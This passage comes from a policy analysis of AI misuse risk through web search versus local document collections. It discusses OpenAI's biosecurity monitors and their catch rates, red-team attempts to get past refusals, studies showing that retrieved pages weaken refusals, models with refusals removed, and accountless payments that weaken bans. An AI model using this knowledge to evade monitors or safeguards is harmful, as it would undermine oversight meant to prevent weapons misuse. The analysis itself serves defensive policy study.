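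Larger models gained less, and in some subjects their scores fell. When Llama 3.3 70B used CompactDS, its score dropped from 78.2% to 73.1% in biology and from 50.8% to 45.4% in chemistry. QwQ 32B, an open-weight model trained to reason at length, scored 58.1% on the harder GPQA Diamond questions without search and 63.1% with either Google or CompactDS. If Google stands in for hosted search, then hosted search added 5 points and the local collection matched that gain. This is only one test of 198 questions, which were designed to be hard to answer by searching the web.

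A few systems specialise in scientific papers. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, combined language models with retrieval to write summaries of research. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), the paper on PaperQA2, includes a task that multiple-choice exams leave out, in which annotators had to say whether passages from papers contradicted a particular claim, without deciding which was right. Someone using the literature for a real project faces this kind of problem constantly, so tests like it should be a better guide to misuse than GPQA. However, both systems are too old to show what current models can do.

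#### Practising on a local collection

Developers of search agents now often train them on local collections, mainly to save money. *HybridResearcher* (2026) uses 21 million documents, mostly from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, because paid searches are costly at that scale and live results keep changing. LiteResearcher's agent made 73.2 million calls to its local tools during training. The same number of Brave searches, at $5 per 1,000, would have cost about $366,000.

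The skills an agent learns by searching local documents seem to carry over to live search. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compared two agents after the same short training, one on a local copy of Wikipedia and the other on live Google results. The agent trained on Wikipedia reached more than 96% of the other's accuracy, and its training was 13 times faster.

Live search still works better than a local collection when the agent is answering questions. In *MM-DeepResearch* (2026), which tests questions about images, live search consistently performed better, although the local collection came fairly close.

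### Which collections go out of date

How much a self-hosted user loses by relying on an old collection depends on the task. The loss is probably small in biology and chemistry, because standard laboratory methods and the basic properties of organisms and chemicals have been in print for years, and new papers add to that literature without replacing most of it. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have compared the same agent's performance on hazardous biology tasks with an old collection and with a current one.

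The CompactDS results offer a little support. Lyu and colleagues tested two copies of Wikipedia separately, one from December 2018 and one from March 2023. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.0% with the older copy and 49.4% with the newer one. It did better with the older copy in biology (53.8% against 46.2%) and slightly better in chemistry (26.8% against 24.6%). This doesn't show that older is better, because the copies differed in more than their dates and there were few biology questions. But more than four extra years of Wikipedia made no obvious difference to the model's scores on questions of this kind.

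An old collection would be more of a handicap when a task involves recent discoveries. It would also lack later corrections and retractions, so a model that had only the original paper might repeat its mistakes.

A document collection saved last year won't cover a software flaw that became public last week. A user can add the flaw's description or patch by hand, or keep up with new flaws in general by refreshing a handful of sources every day, without copying the whole web again.

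Facts about people are the hardest to keep locally because they are scattered over millions of pages, and nobody can tell in advance which pages will matter. Someone researching many people would need either to run a very large crawl often or to use a search service that somebody else keeps up to date.

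## What search providers can see and refuse

Anyone who relies on another company's search index must send it their queries. If purchased search is nearly as good as hosted search, the biggest remaining difference may be who can monitor the user. The developer of a hosted product sees the whole conversation and can end it, while a search seller usually sees only short queries.

### Safeguards around hosted search

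ChatGPT agent is a well-documented example, though OpenAI described its safeguards in July 2025 and has probably changed some of them since.

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. When testers with relevant PhDs wrote prompts designed to get past this training, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time. It did so 96.9% of the time on a sample of risky prompts resembling ordinary traffic.

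Two monitors then check for what the training misses. A fast classifier decides whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides how dangerous the text is and whether the user may see it. The monitors scan the agent's searches as well as the conversation, so OpenAI has a chance to stop a conversation that begins innocently but leads to a worrying query. OpenAI doesn't list retrieved pages separately among the things it scans.

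In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognised 96.0% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. If both rates held for the same traffic, the two together would catch about 80% of dangerous content (0.960 × 0.838). More than a third of what the reasoning model flagged in that set was not dangerous, so some legitimate biologists will also have their work blocked.

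OpenAI expects that someone building a weapon would have to keep asking for weeks or months, so it doesn't need to catch every message. If each dangerous message had an independent 80% chance of being caught, three in a row would get through less than 1% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a trick that gets past the monitors once may well do so again. OpenAI therefore invites selected researchers to look for such tricks and rewards them for finding any. It also has biology experts review suspicious accounts, tries to recognise banned users who return under another name, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

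In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praises this system on behalf of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, but asks how well it would resist deliberate attempts to defeat it and how quickly OpenAI would notice a malicious user. Later evidence on hosted products in general is mixed. Anthropic has reported blocking possible efforts to build biological weapons, but *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts got detailed and dangerous suggestions from public chatbots. There seems to be no public case from 2026 in which a user's searches, rather than the rest of the conversation, revealed malicious intent.

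Hosted products also refuse some searches about people. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent refused 98.5% of the tasks that would have invaded someone's privacy.

### Retrieved pages can weaken refusals

Search also makes a hosted product harder to control, because a model is more likely to comply with a harmful request just after reading a web page on the subject.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, measured how web retrieval affects compliance with harmful requests in eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 320 requests and more than 1,400 real web pages, and had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). With retrieval, the average rating rose from 1.80 to 2.66, and the share of responses rated 3 or higher rose from 28.7% to 47.1%.

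The researchers chose the pages, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find such pages by itself. In a separate check, most models sometimes ran a search when given only the harmful request.

The effect was mostly much smaller in the leading hosted models, which were tested on a narrower set of pages. Scores for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude model rose by less than 0.1 points, and those for two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. The open-weight models' scores rose by 0.45 on comparable pages. All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones.

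Filters helped but didn't solve the problem. A filter that checked only the pages left about 75% of them unflagged. A filter that checked the finished answers reduced the share of harmful responses to 5.1% with retrieval, compared with 3.6% without it, but also flagged more than a fifth of harmless answers. Irrelevant pages had almost no effect on the models, so a provider can't tune its search tool to avoid the problem without losing the relevant results that make search useful.

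An earlier study points in the same direction. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without search, and also tested versions of four of them that had been modified to remove their refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused in one of the study's two tests. The ranges cover two web search agents.

| Model | No search | Web search | Refusals removed, no search |
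|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 67–72% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 61–62% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 57–61% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 47–57% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 57–63% | not tested |

Every model refused less often with search. Telling the models to consider safety before searching and answering usually restored some of the lost refusals, but didn't reliably restore all of them. More accurate retrieval didn't make the models less safe.

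This effect hardly matters to someone who runs a model with its refusals removed, because few refusals remain to weaken. In the table, removing refusals had at least as large an effect as adding search in all four models, though only barely in Llama and Mistral. Yu and colleagues didn't test the modified models with search, which might have weakened the remaining refusals. But a serious adversary would presumably train those away too, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

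These results also make it harder to measure what search contributes. When Nawal and colleagues traced some of the harmful responses, they found that the dangerous details were often missing from the retrieved page and seemed to come from the model itself. A hosted product may therefore give more harmful help when search is on, even if the search results supplied none of that help. Testing a version that never refuses, as SecureBio did with ChatGPT agent, avoids this confusion.

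### What search sellers keep

Brave keeps queries for up to 90 days for billing, troubleshooting and preventing abuse. It can link them to a customer's account but not to the people who use that customer's app. This limits Brave's ability to trace a query to a person when the customer is a chatbot company with a million users, but much less when someone runs a model alone, because the customer and the user are then the same person.

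Large customers can often avoid even this record through zero data retention, in which the seller promises not to keep the queries it receives. Brave offers it on enterprise plans. Exa extended it to all its search products in August 2025, and *Zero Data Retention across Exa Search Products* (Bryk, 2025) promoted it for research on "sensitive topics". All three services that Cloudflare resells support it for searches made through Cloudflare, although the requests still appear in the customer's own Cloudflare logs.

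Brave's promise to delete queries doesn't cover records that the law requires it to keep. Brave and Exa also point out that services scraping Google or Bing can't promise that those companies will delete the query. The reasoning is sound, though Brave and Exa have an interest in saying this because they sell access to their own indexes.

Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want their queries deleted, but OpenAI's approach to biological misuse depends on noticing a pattern over weeks, and a search provider that deletes each query immediately can't do that. It can still check queries as they arrive, and it might also count how many look suspicious without keeping the text. Under zero data retention, Exa already keeps an optional code that a customer can attach to a request to show which of its users made it.

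#### Paying without an account

In November 2026 Brave began accepting a small cryptocurrency payment for each request in place of an account and API key, as reported in AlternativeTo's *Brave Search API adds x402 payments for AI agents* (2026). The feature is meant for AI agents that buy services as they need them. Tavily, Exa and You.com accept similar payments.

Paying this way doesn't make the buyer anonymous. Brave screens for abuse using the paying wallet's address, and warns that the payment stays permanently on a public ledger, where other people may be able to link it to the buyer. You.com's *Machine Payments for the Web Search and Finance Research APIs* explains that zero data retention doesn't cover these purchases, because the company applies it to a particular organisation's keys. A You.com customer therefore can't search without an account and also keep the queries from being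 stored.

Still, accountless payment makes bans less effective, because a user whose wallet is blocked can create a new one more easily than a new identity backed by a payment card. Brave evidently sees some value in knowing its customers, since it asks for payment details on all its ordinary plans partly to prevent misuse.

### What sellers forbid and what they screen

Every seller with published rules bans obvious misuse, usually in broad terms. Brave's *Search API Terms of Use*, last updated in February 2026, prohibit use in connection with hacking, surveillance, "hazardous material" or any illegal activity. They also require customers to monitor their own users and suspend those who break the rules. That requirement makes sense for a company with an app, but a person who self-hosts a model for their own use has no other users to monitor.

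Tavily goes further in a policy dated October 2026. It bans content that enables malware, phishing or "weapons-related wrongdoing", and reserves the right to monitor and audit customers and to suspend them without notice. The policy mentions weapons only in that phrase but has a long list of rules on personal information. Customers may not use Tavily for stalking, for exposing people who have tried to stay anonymous, or for selling profiles of individuals. If Tavily suspects that a customer is collecting information on people in bulk, it can ask what the information is for, where it came from and who will receive it.

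These rules cover roughly the right task, because self-hosted users most need someone else's index when they research many people. A seller that enforced such rules could therefore make a real difference, but Tavily hasn't said how often it enforces them.

None of these sellers publicly describes checking queries for signs of weapons work. Exa has a filter for unsafe content, but it is off unless the customer turns it on, and it applies to results rather than queries. One of Google Cloud's search products has a filter for explicit content, which customers can switch off. Filters like these protect a customer's users from unpleasant results and aren't designed to stop misuse by the customer. Sellers may do more than they disclose. Brave mentions abuse screening, for example, though "abuse" could just as easily mean fraud or excessive traffic.

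### Should sellers screen for weapons work?

There seems to be no detailed public proposal for search sellers to screen queries and customers, but they could follow the model of DNA synthesis. Many companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences and vet buyers. A search seller could likewise flag certain queries, ask customers about repeated flags, and require an account for its most capable services.

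Screening searches is only loosely comparable to screening DNA orders. A DNA order is a fairly unusual purchase, and the sequence itself is evidence of what the buyer could make. A query about growing cells could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack, and the search provider has little else to go on. Exa lets customers describe the goal behind a search, which would help, but the field is optional and people can lie in it.

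Malicious searches are also extremely rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 searches in 10 million come from people planning harm, and that a screen catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other searches. The screen would produce about 10,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Looking for patterns across many queries from the same customer would improve that ratio, but only if the seller keeps the queries and knows which ones belong together.

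A search provider that screened queries on its own would mostly lose customers to its competitors. Even if all providers took part, someone working in biology or chemistry could search a downloaded collection of papers without anyone else seeing the queries. Screening would therefore help least in these fields, where the possible harm is greatest. It would be more useful against tasks that need current information, such as researching many people or finding organisations that still run vulnerable software.

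I would expect modest benefits from some cheaper measures, such as keeping accountless customers to low volumes and reviewing accounts that trigger repeated warnings.

### Restricting hazardous papers and data

Another approach is to keep the most dangerous information out of every search index. Under the usual proposal, nearly all biological data would stay open, and researchers would need approval to see the small part that could most help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Journals could also require approval to read the methods sections of a few papers.

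One precedent is discouraging. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish two studies of bird flu transmission without the details needed to repeat them. Officials struggled to find a practical way to give those details only to scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out that year.

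Existing copies are the main obstacle to restricting anything already published. Removing a paper from a journal's website doesn't remove it from Common Crawl's archives, collections that people have downloaded, or the weights of models trained on it. A takedown might even show people which papers to look for. Restrictions therefore make much more sense for unpublished results and for large new datasets that only a few laboratories can produce.

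These restrictions also hinder legitimate research. Scientists use the same information to develop vaccines and check one another's work, and an approval process would probably be hardest on small laboratories and on researchers in countries with little influence over it. Restricting a few datasets might be manageable, but restricting whole subjects would seriously damage virology.

Unlike refusals and account bans, a restriction at the source would work against self-hosted users as well.
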